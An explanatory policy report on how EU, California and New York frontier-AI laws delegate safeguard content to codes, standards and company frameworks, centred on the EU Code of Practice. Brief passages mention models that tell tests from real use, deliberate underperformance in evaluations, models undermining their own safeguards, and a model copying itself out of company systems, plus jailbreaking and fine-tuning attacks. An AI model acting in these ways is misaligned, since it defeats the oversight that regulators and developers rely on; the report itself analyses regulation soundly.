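# How AI laws leave the content of safeguards to codes, standards and developers' own frameworks

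## What do these laws leave unwritten, and why?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they can write text and software, answer scientific questions and increasingly carry out long tasks by themselves. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on the severe risks that these models may bring. The EU's AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its category for the most capable models, to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", in the text the Council of the European Union published in 2024. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires each large frontier developer to write, publish and follow its own framework for managing catastrophic risk. It defines a large frontier developer as a company with annual revenue above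 $500 million that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires a similar framework. Developers must review it at least once a year, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

None of the three laws specifies which safeguard a model needs once it can do something dangerous. Suppose a developer finds that its new model can give expert help with a biological weapon. SB 53 covers this case, because its definition of catastrophic risk, in the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes "expert-level assistance" with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. But the statute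 does not specify whether the developer should train the model to refuse such requests, offer it only to vetted laboratories, or keep it off the market. The laws come closest to naming a safeguard in their security requirements. The AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model, and SB 53 requires a framework to cover the protection of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Neither law specifies how strong that protection must be.

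### If-then rules and the readiness problem

A safeguard, which the laws call a "mitigation", is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. A threshold is a level of capability at which further safeguards are required. An if-then rule links a threshold to a safeguard: if a model can do X, then its developer must have safeguard Y in place. AI companies adopted such rules before any law required them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

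The computing figures in the laws, 10^26 operations in California and 10^25 in the EU, help to decide which models or companies a law covers. They are not thresholds in the sense used above, because they are a rough stand-in for capability and do not show whether a particular model can help anyone make a weapon.

An if-then rule is useful only if the safeguard it requires is ready when the capability that triggers it appears. The readiness problem is the difficulty of specifying, building and testing a safeguard before that capability exists. Testing may be the hardest part. Testers can try a filter against weapons advice on a weak model, but any advice that gets through will be worthless, so they will not learn how much harm the same failure would do with a stronger model. The EU's legislators conceded something similar in the Act's recitals, the numbered reasons at the head of an EU law.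 They wrote in Recital 111 that the full range of a model's capabilities "could be better understood after its placing on the market".

Developers have already met a mild version of the problem. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The safeguards were ready in time, but no measurement had clearly shown that the models crossed the threshold.

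Four questions bring out how far any rule deals with the readiness problem. Together they make up a readiness test, which is an analytical tool and has no standing in any of the three laws:

1. Can anyone measure the threshold?
2. Does the rule name the safeguard?
3. Can anyone show that the safeguard works?
4. What must happen if the safeguard is missing when a model reaches the threshold?

An invented rule might read, "If a model scores above 80 per cent on a published virology examination, its developer shall fit a filter that blocks requests about dangerous pathogens." The rule names its safeguard, and its threshold is measurable, since anyone with access to the model can run the examination. However, 80 per cent may not mark the point of real danger, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could escape notice.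 The rule also sets no figure for how many requests the filter may miss, so a developer whose filter catches only half of them has complied. And if the model scores 85 per cent in March but the filter will not be ready until September, the rule does not settle whether the developer may release the model or use it internally in the meantime.

A legislator could fix this by adding that the developer must not release the model until independent testers have spent 500 hours trying to get past the filter and failed. That would settle all four questions, at least for release. But it would also set the technique, the test, the pass mark and the number of hours, possibly years before the first model they apply to. Any of these may turn out to be wrong. For instance, a filter that runs on the developer's servers does nothing once somebody else has the weights. Replacing "a filter" with "appropriate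 measures" would keep the rule from going out of date, but the rule would then no longer name a safeguard.

### Techniques, results and plans

Three kinds of rule underlie this choice. A rule can prescribe a technique, as the invented one does by requiring a filter. It can prescribe a result and leave the means open, for example by requiring that novices with access to the model get no further in a supervised trial than novices with a search engine. Or it can prescribe a planning process, in which the developer must decide how it will look for the danger and what it will do if it finds it, write this down, and keep to it.

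Each kind of rule requires different knowledge. For a technique rule, the legislator must know what works. For a result rule, someone must be able to measure the outcome. With a rare catastrophe, that means finding a good substitute measure, because nobody can wait for attacks to happen and count them. A planning rule requires neither kind of knowledge from the legislator, which makes it attractive when the subject is new, but a developer can carry out every step of its plan and still have a weak safeguard.

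SB 53 is mainly a planning rule with a duty to publish. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026) describes the two state laws together as a "disclosure-driven framework". The AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risks reads more like a result rule, but the article does not specify how much the provider must reduce the risk.

Legislators can be more specific when the capability is already in use. In July 2026 the EU banned certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The recitals to the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), list safeguards that a provider could use, among them data cleaning, refusal training, output controls and abuse detection. Under the recitals, adequate measures must match the state of the art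 and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The list is only illustrative and appears in the recitals rather than the articles, but it gives much more detail than the AI Act's article on systemic risk gives on weapons. Systems that make such images were in widespread use by then, so legislators could look at actual misuse and countermeasures.

### Four forms of delegation

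A law delegates when it leaves someone else to write the content of a duty. These laws delegate in four ways, which differ in who writes the content, when they write it, and whether it is binding.

No one is appointed to define what a state-of-the-art clause requires. The AI Act requires providers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and what this means at any given time depends on what researchers and other companies have worked out by then. The clause is binding as soon as the duty applies because it is in the statute, and its content changes as methods improve, without any need to amend the law. But a provider may not learn whether its methods were good enough until a regulator or a court decides.

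Drafters usually start writing a code of practice once the law is in place. Thirteen scientists led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice over eleven months, with more than 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments (Soder and Prović, 2025, *From Code to Compliance*). The legislators wanted codes to focus on "specific risk assessment and mitigation measures" (European Commission, *Recital 116*). A code does not bind providers that decline to sign, but they must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting their duties. If the code proves inadequate, the amended *Article 56* allows the Commission to set binding common rules itself.

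Technical standards come from specialist bodies, which for the AI Act are the European standards organisations. They write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and Soder and Prović note that the process can take years. Following a harmonised standard is also voluntary, but it brings a stronger legal benefit called the presumption of conformity, which means that the authorities presume the company has met the duties the standard covers. Codes of practice carry no such presumption, as the European Parliament and Council confirmed in 2026. Under the Act, providers may rely on the code until a harmonised standard appears.

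A developer writes the framework for its own models and revises it as it learns more, in California at least once a year "as appropriate". SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to approve the framework, but it does require the company to comply with what it has published. In New York, the state may also write some of the content. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the RAISE Act gives a new state office the power to make rules.

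Codes, standards and developers' frameworks also refer to one another. The EU's AI Act leaves the content of safeguards to a code, which leaves part of it to companies by requiring each provider of a model with systemic risk to write its own framework. According to Soder and Prović, the code also calls for state-of-the-art safeguards without specifying which ones. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to explain how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A reader looking for a named safeguard can follow these references through several documents and end up back at what companies already do.

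### The case for delegating, and the first objection

The California Legislature gave its reasons in the findings at the start of SB 53. It wanted to "leverage industry expertise" and recognise leading safety practices, and it observed that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice. But not every developer reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public, so the Legislature concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and standardised. It aimed to increase transparency, but acknowledged that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

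The other reason was the speed at which the technology changes. The findings describe the frontier as "rapidly evolving", and according to the AI Act's recitals, even the Act's computing threshold is expected to need adjustment as algorithms and hardware improve. Soder and Prović write that very specific rules become obsolete before anyone applies them, while vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply. On their account, the EU deliberately kept the Act broad so that it would not become obsolete, and used the code to clarify what compliance requires. Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

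These are good reasons for not writing a filter and a pass mark into a statute, but weaker reasons for letting the company choose them. SB 53 requires a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" thresholds and safeguards, which leaves developers a lot of discretion. One developer might set its threshold at the point where a model gives a novice meaningful help with a pathogen, and another at the point where the novice could finish the weapon with no other help. Both would have described an approach, but the second would not owe its safeguards until later, perhaps much later. Because the law holds each company to its own framework, a cautious lawyer has some reason to advise promising less.

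Defenders of the state laws can answer that publication limits this. Outsiders can compare the two frameworks and ask why one is laxer, and SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days, with a justification. This requirement makes it harder to weaken a framework quietly, but it does much less about a framework that was lax from the start or a change with an unconvincing justification.

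The public seems to distrust both developers and government regulators to decide what the safeguards should be. Soder and Prović cite surveys in which 82 per cent of US voters said that technology executives cannot regulate themselves, and 63 per cent thought that government regulators lack an adequate understanding of new technologies. These figures measure confidence, so they cannot show which arrangement produces better safeguards, but they do explain why a code drafted by independent experts is appealing.

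The objection applies to standards and the state of the art as well as to company frameworks. Soder and Prović note that standards bodies may charge participation fees that keep smaller organisations out, which gives large companies more say. The state of the art also depends heavily on a few firms. The EU code's drafters expected its safety chapter to cover between five and fifteen providers at any one time, and many of the most advanced safeguards in use will be ones those providers chose to build.

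## How does the EU AI Act hand its safety duties to a code?

The AI Act sets out its safety duties for the most capable models in one short paragraph, Article 55(1). A provider that wants to know what to do in practice will turn to the voluntary Code of Practice. Three articles link the Act to the code: Article 51 defines the models, Article 55 imposes the duties and lets providers use a code to show that they meet them, and Article 56 governs how such a code is drawn up.

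### Which models the duties apply to

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model still poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

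This definition is relative, so a model falls into the category if it is about as capable as the best models of the day, whether or not it has any particular dangerous capability. All the duties then apply at once, and Article 51 sets no later threshold for further safeguards.

The computing figure may also stop identifying only the most advanced models. The chairs who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter warned in their opening statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to deal with this, for example by updating the figure, giving providers a quick way to contest the presumption, or exploring thresholds based on capability.

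### What Article 55(1) fixes and what it leaves open

| Duty in Article 55(1) | What the Act fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Evaluate the model | The provider must test the model, include adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave) and document that testing | Which tests to run, for which dangers, and what result is good enough |
| (b) Assess and mitigate systemic risks | The provider must consider risks from the model's development, release and use, and the sources of those risks | Which safeguards to adopt, and how much risk may remain |
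| (c) Report serious incidents | The provider must track and document incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay" | How many days that allows, and which corrective measures to take |
| (d) Protect the model | The provider must secure both the model and its physical infrastructure | Which attackers an "adequate" level of protection must withstand |

The duty to report incidents is the most concrete of the four, perhaps because it concerns events that have already happened. Most safeguards depend on the duty to mitigate, which is the least concrete.

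Article 55 does not forbid a provider from releasing a model whose risks it has failed to reduce. Whether anyone can stop such a release depends on the Commission's enforcement powers, which come from other parts of the Act. Article 55(1) alone therefore answers none of the four questions in the readiness test.

### From the statute to the code

Under Article 55(2), providers can show that they meet these duties by following a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published, by following the standard after that, or by demonstrating "alternative adequate means", which the Commission assesses. According to Recital 117, as reproduced by the data-protection consultancy DATUREX, a provider may choose this last option even when a code or a standard is available.

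The legislators meant the code to be temporary. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025) describes the code as a tool to help companies comply while outside bodies develop the technical standards.

Article 56 is mostly about procedure. The AI Office "shall encourage and facilitate" the drawing up of codes, and may invite providers and national authorities to take part. Civil society, industry and academia may support the process. On risk, a code should cover the type, nature and sources of systemic risks and the "measures, procedures and modalities" for managing them, in proportion to their severity and probability. The article lists these subjects but doesn't specify any safeguards. The AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, need only "aim to ensure" that a code covers the listed subjects and contains commitments, with performance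 indicators "as appropriate".

As a stronger option, the 2024 text let the Commission approve a code through an implementing act, a binding form of secondary legislation. Approval would give the code "general validity within the Union", according to the text quoted in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*. The Act did not define what general validity would mean for a provider that had refused to sign.

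In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) removed the power to formally approve codes. Recital 41 explains that formal approval was not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect". The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result. The regulation did not amend Article 55, so Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code even though the approval procedure no longer exists. Recital 41 addresses this mismatch by stating that providers should be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

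The Act gives the Commission one way to make rules for everybody. Article 56(9) required codes to be ready by 2 May 2025. If nobody could finish a code by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office judged it inadequate, the Commission "may" set common rules through implementing acts, but it has no duty to. The article also does not require those rules to be more specific than the code they replace.

### What a signature is worth

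The code's first stated objective is to guide providers in demonstrating compliance with the Act, although following the code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The Commission could therefore find that a signatory had broken Article 55 even if it had carried out every measure. A provider that departs from the code does not automatically break the law, because the legal duty is in the Act.

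Recital 41 of the 2026 law rules out a "presumption of compliance" for providers that join the code. Some early legal advice had told them to expect one, including UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, a law firm's briefing from the summer of 2025.

Signatories get a lighter and more predictable relationship with the regulator. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the code. The Commission also said that if a signatory had not carried out every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office would not necessarily treat that as a breach and would assume good faith. It gave the example of the code's cybersecurity measures, which take time to build. Signatories may withdraw at any time, and an updated code does not bind them automatically, since the Commission will invite them to sign the new version.

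These benefits depended on the Commission and the AI Board finding the code adequate. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* reports that they did so on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply. In the Commission's opinion, the code "adequately covers" Articles 53 and 55 (Article 53 sets transparency and copyright duties for all general-purpose models). CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* adds that the code has no key performance indicators and that the Commission can reassess it.

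The Commission's opinion was only that a provider following the code would address all the subjects the Act requires. It did not judge any company's safeguards, and could not have, because the code leaves each signatory to set these out in its own framework. While the Commission stands by that opinion, it has no reason to use Article 56(9).

### How the experts wrote the code

The Commission appointed independent experts to chair four working groups. One group wrote the chapters on transparency and copyright. The other three wrote the Safety and Security chapter, which they divided into risk assessment, technical mitigation and internal governance. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired the technical mitigation group.

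The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The three rounds of written feedback up to the third draft drew 427, 354 and 336 submissions, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). This was almost ten weeks after the statutory deadline and little more than three weeks before duties began for providers of new models. Providers of models already on the market have until August 2027, according to Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

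The finished code has twelve commitments, ten of them in the safety chapter. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), counts 40 measures that set out these commitments in more detail.

The safety chapter became shorter between the third draft in March, which had sixteen safety commitments, and the final text in July. Some of the reduction came from merging commitments, such as those on documentation and public transparency. But the final text also gives less detail. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a client guide from the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes the detail on what a company's risk framework should contain as "stripped back", with more weight on general principles.

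For example, the third draft set a minimum security level for model weights, SL3, from a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. SL3 is meant to stop capable attackers short of states. The final text instead lets each signatory define its own security goal, as long as it covers both outside attackers and insiders. A regulator must therefore decide whether a company chose a suitable goal before it can check the company's security, whereas under the draft it could have checked against a published level.

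The chairs could defend the change with the usual argument that general rules take longer to go out of date. The chapter's recitals also allow providers to show that another measure works as well or better. The chairs wrote of "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but still considered their chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. They may also have had little choice, because a code meant to help providers comply with the Act is open to attack if it demands more than the Act does.

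But the detail missing from the code has to come from somewhere else. Paul, Weiss suggests that the Commission may be hoping for a "market-led consensus" on what frameworks should contain. That consensus could form in the taskforce that signatories have set up, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code coherently. If it forms there, the companies subject to the duty will have had a large part in defining it, without the public drafts and hundreds of submissions that went into the code.

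### What industry and civil society objected to

Meta attacked the code most directly. When it refused to sign on 18 July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went far beyond the scope of the Act. Meta has at least an argument on the second point, because Article 55(1) is so general that almost any specific measure can look like an addition. But that generality also helps the drafters, since a duty to mitigate systemic risks must include some specific measures to mean anything.

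Other companies objected mainly to matters outside the safety chapter. xAI, which develops the Grok models, accepted that part of the code promotes AI safety. But it called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" and other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation", as quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Google signed but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences.

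Civil-society groups had the opposite worry, that the rules leave too much to the companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy. The signatories, who include two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, support the code and want the Commission to enforce it in full. But they observe that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about matters like computing use and evaluation results.

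This criticism seems to overlap with industry's complaints only in that both sides think the text leaves important questions to be settled later. The letter's remedy is more practical, because the EU could build that capacity without reopening the code.

### Who has signed, and what the others must do

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has made the same commitments on severe risks as the full signatories but must show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

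Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 signatories at the start, and the European Commission listed 28 in April 2026. By September, eight had disappeared from the list, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and one new company had appeared. The list gives no reasons for the changes. None of the eight is a leading model developer, so their departure matters little for the safety chapter, which concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

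Meta's absence matters more, and the company was still not on the list in September 2026. In July, Reinisch (2026) announced in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that Meta had agreed to sign a different EU code, which deals with identifying and labelling AI-generated content and has no bearing on Article 55. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from the general-purpose code's list of signatories.

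According to the Commission's FAQ, a provider that does not sign the code must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, "for instance by carrying out a gap analysis" against the code. The AI Office may also make more requests for information and for access to the provider's models to evaluate them, because it will know less about how the provider works.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, interprets these to mean that the Office expects companies either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. He says the Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article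 55. Meta was free to reject the code, but it will probably have to explain its safeguards by comparing them with the code's.

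## What does the EU code require before a dangerous capability arrives?

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, includes several measures in that chapter for models that do not exist yet.

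### Thresholds that a model has not reached

Each signatory to the code writes its own thresholds, called "systemic risk tiers". Under Measure 4.1, tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, and at least one must lie beyond what the model can do now. Tiers are compulsory for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. For any other systemic risk it identifies, a signatory may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

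The code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so once a model reaches the highest tier, the signatory has to add another above it. But the code does not limit how far above the model's current capabilities that tier may be. A company could define its next cyber tier as the ability to shut down a national power grid without help, and its models could become far more dangerous before reaching it. The company would have to justify this choice, and the tier must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. The AI Office could object to a tier that was plainly too distant, but the definition does not settle what counts as too distant.

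The requirement that tiers be measurable may also be weaker than it seems, because it does not expressly call for a finished test for a capability that no model has yet. The code is stricter about the tests that signatories do run. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods to draw out everything the model can do, put in at least as much effort as the relevant attackers could, and minimise the chance that the model deliberately underperforms.

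Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin, which comes closer than anything else in the chapter to addressing the readiness problem directly. When a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must allow for improvements in the model after testing, for tests that missed something, and for users who get round the safeguards. The code requires the margin to be appropriate for the risk but gives no figure or method for setting it.

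### Plans for the next tier

Measure 1.1 requires the framework to contain a "high-level description" of the safeguards the company would need at every tier, including the one that no model has reached. The company does not need to have built, tested or budgeted for those safeguards.

The company must also estimate in its framework when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier it has already reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company may draw on surveys and joint forecasts with other providers. It must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate could help identify safeguards that will be late. If a company expects to pass the next tier in nine months and its safeguard will take a year to build, the safeguard will be three months late. But no measure requires the company to estimate how long the safeguard will take,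 so the framework need not show the delay.

Before releasing a model, the signatory must prepare a second document about it, the Model Report. Measure 7.2 requires the report to justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and to list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A signatory might argue that the risks are acceptable because the model cannot carry out long attacks by itself. It would then list the arrival of new tools that let the model do so. If a listed condition occurs and materially undermines the justification, Measure 7.6 requires the signatory to update the report.

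Measure 7.3 requires the company to describe at a high level how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, how later versions and more advanced models may differ, and which new safeguards it intends to add for them. The company must report the new safeguards it plans, but this measure does not require it to plan any. In its yearly review of the framework, the company must also consider whether its processes and measures suit the models it expects to develop and release over the following 12 months.

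The AI Office may receive these documents only shortly before a model's release, or after it. A signatory must finalise its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy, so the Office could receive a new framework as late as about a week before release. The Model Report is due by the day of release, but a company acting in good faith may send the full version up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim report without delay. The company does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve either document.

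The public sees less, because signatories publish summaries of both documents only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may also remove commercially sensitive information and anything whose publication would weaken a safeguard. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether a summary is vague because the plan is vague or because details were removed.

The code seems to call mostly for kinds of planning that several companies had already described in public. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the draft's safety and security measures, it found relevant passages from at least five of them. A relevant passage does not show that a company would comply, and the final text differs from the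 draft.

### Who decides whether the risk is acceptable

The chapter's firmest rule, in Measure 4.2, is that a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The rule covers work inside the company as well as public release. The company must also act early if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. Before going ahead, it must add safeguards and reassess the risks. Where necessary, it must restrict the model, withdraw it or keep it off the market.

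This rule is an important addition, since Article 55 of the AI Act has no equivalent. However, the company makes the determination itself, using criteria it wrote. The glossary defines these as the criteria in the company's framework for deciding whether risks are acceptable, and the code sets no maximum level of risk. Two companies with equally dangerous models could therefore both follow Measure 4.2 even if only one of them stopped.

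Some frameworks contain "marginal-risk clauses", which let a provider consider changing its safety approach because competitors are releasing increasingly capable and possibly unsafe models. The reasoning is presumably that one more dangerous model adds little risk if similar ones are already available. Measure 4.1 does not mention these clauses, but the AI Office discussed them at a meeting of the signatories' taskforce on 17 July 2026. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the Office stressed that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German trade report in Digital Magazin, adds that the Office set strict requirements for evidence and procedure. This narrows a large gap in Measure 4.2. If a company could treat a risk as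 acceptable whenever a rival had already taken it, the least careful developer would in practice set the limit for all of them.

The wider complaint is that the AI Office has to enforce other people's definitions. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose that these are choices. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Her point about disclosure is partly out of date for signatories, since Measure 7.2 requires them to describe how they decided to proceed, and Measure 10.1 requires them to keep track of key decisions and supply them on request. But she is right that the results are hard to compare, because each company describes its decisions in its own terms.

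### Why the code is specific about security

The chapter treats safety mitigations, which affect what a model does for its users, very differently from security mitigations, which stop people from stealing the model or getting unauthorised access to it.

Measure 5.1 requires "appropriate" safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". This pressure includes jailbreaking, in which a user words a request so as to get round the model's refusals, and fine-tuning attacks, which remove the refusals by training the model further. The measure gives eight examples of safeguards:

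1. filtering and cleaning the training data
2. monitoring and filtering what goes into and comes out of the model
3. training the model to refuse certain requests
4. releasing it in stages, for example to vetted users first
5. giving other organisations tools to reduce the risks
6. techniques that give strong quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour
7. techniques for making groups of AI agents safe, such as ways to identify each agent
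8. other emerging methods, such as defences against a model that undermines its own safeguards

The code does not require signatories to use any particular one of these. The list includes both measures that companies already use and methods that are still closer to research goals, such as the quantitative guarantees. The code does not link any of the eight to a specific capability, or say how many attacks a safeguard may let through and still count as "sufficiently robust".

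Measure 6.2 refers signatories to Appendix 4, which lists 25 security objectives and at least one control for each. Companies must keep a secure register of every device and location that holds a model's weights. They must encrypt the weights in storage and in transit "as appropriate", using at least 256-bit encryption, and check at least every six months who and what has access to them. The list also covers background checks on staff, physical access to data centres, and software that detects intruders. A company may replace a listed control with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the replacement in its Model Report.

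Alongside the appendix, Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to set a goal naming the attackers it intends to resist, which must include "non-state external threats". The glossary describes these as operations roughly comparable to a team of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the attack, with major attack infrastructure already in place but no access to the target. This resembles the attacker behind the SL3 level that the drafters removed. Because every goal must cover this threat, companies are mostly free only to aim higher. A company must also protect against any other attackers it expects given what its models can do, such as a foreign intelligence service, but it decides for itself which attackers to expect.

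There are good reasons to be more specific about security. The aim is to keep unauthorised people away from the weights, whatever the model can do, and encryption protects a weak model the same way it protects a strong one. A company can install and test most of Appendix 4's controls years before it has anything dangerous to protect, so the readiness problem is fairly mild for security. An inspector can also check quite easily whether a register exists or the weights are encrypted.

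A filter against weapons advice is much harder to prepare because it has to distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones that may look almost identical. According to the chapter's recitals, companies should reduce biological risks without unduly damaging useful biomedical abilities, but finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge".

That is a good reason to leave the technique open, but the code leaves the result open too. It could have described a jailbreaker as it describes a thief. For example, it could have required a company's safeguards to withstand ten skilled people who spend several months trying to get help with a cyberattack, and left the company to work out how. Appendix 3 goes some way towards this by requiring evaluators to match the abilities of relevant attackers, but the company decides who those attackers are. Testers would still have had to agree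 on which answers were dangerous, but specifying the attacker would have given the AI Office a common standard that did not go out of date when companies changed their filters.

A company can implement every control in Appendix 4 and still have its model weights stolen by a team of ten, so the code also requires measures such as simulated attacks to check that the controls meet the security goal. The appendix is least detailed where security depends on the model's abilities. The glossary's definition of insider threats includes AI models, and a signatory must reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of the company's systems. The appendix names only sandboxes for this purpose, which are isolated environments in which the model runs, "such as virtual machines and code execution isolation". It does not specify how strong a sandbox must be for a model that is good at breaking into computers.

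### A provider with two cyber tiers

Suppose a provider defines two tiers for cyber offence. A model reaches Tier 1 if it solves at least 25 of 50 exercises on finding and exploiting a flaw in ordinary business software. It reaches Tier 2 if it takes over a simulated corporate network without human help in at least three of ten attempts. The provider's current model solves 35 of the exercises and never takes over the network, so it has reached only Tier 1.

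METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published an example framework, based mainly on the code, that a provider could use as a starting point. It combines sample wording with placeholders, and METR warns that it may not fully comply. The provider in this example would have to file the following.

| Subject | What it must file | What it may leave vague |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers (Measure 4.1) | Both tiers, how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and why this works | How much more dangerous a model may become between Tier 1 and Tier 2 |
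| Safeguards for each tier (Measure 1.1) | A high-level description of the safety and security measures that each tier would need | Which techniques it will use at Tier 2, how well they must work and when they will be ready |
| Forecast (Measure 1.1) | An estimate, with reasons, of when a model will go beyond Tier 1 | The exact date, since a wide range will do |
| Reasons for releasing the current model (Measure 7.2) | A detailed justification, the safety margin and the conditions that would undermine the justification | How large a margin is large enough |
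| Current safeguards (Measure 7.3) | All the safeguards in use, how they meet the code's requirements and where they fall short | What success rate against attackers counts as "sufficiently robust" |
| Coming models (Measure 7.3) | A high-level account of the next six months and any new safeguards it intends to add | Almost everything about a safeguard it has not yet decided to build |

The provider's entry for Tier 2 might read, "We will strengthen our monitoring, limit access to trusted customers and increase security in line with the risk." This describes safeguards at a high level, so it arguably satisfies Measure 1.1. The AI Office could object that the framework as a whole must be state of the art and that better frameworks give more detail, but it would have to make that case. The provider has less discretion over security, because the controls in Appendix 4 apply whatever it writes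 about Tier 2, though it may phase them in as its models improve.

Suppose the provider forecast Tier 2 for the end of next year, but a new model takes over the network in four out of ten attempts this summer. The monitoring system the provider planned to use needs another four months of work. What the provider must do now depends largely on how its criteria are worded. If they treat any Tier 2 model without that system as an unacceptable risk, the provider must not release, use or continue developing the model until it has reduced the risk. It might do so sooner in another way, such as by giving access only to a few security firms, and then assess the risk again.

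If the criteria require only "proportionate" safeguards at Tier 2, the provider could decide that its existing filters are good enough for now. It would have to justify this decision in detail in the Model Report and include a safety margin. It could also rewrite its criteria if it recorded how and why in a changelog and gave the new version to the AI Office within five business days. The code does not require the Office's consent, but the new criteria would still have to be appropriate.

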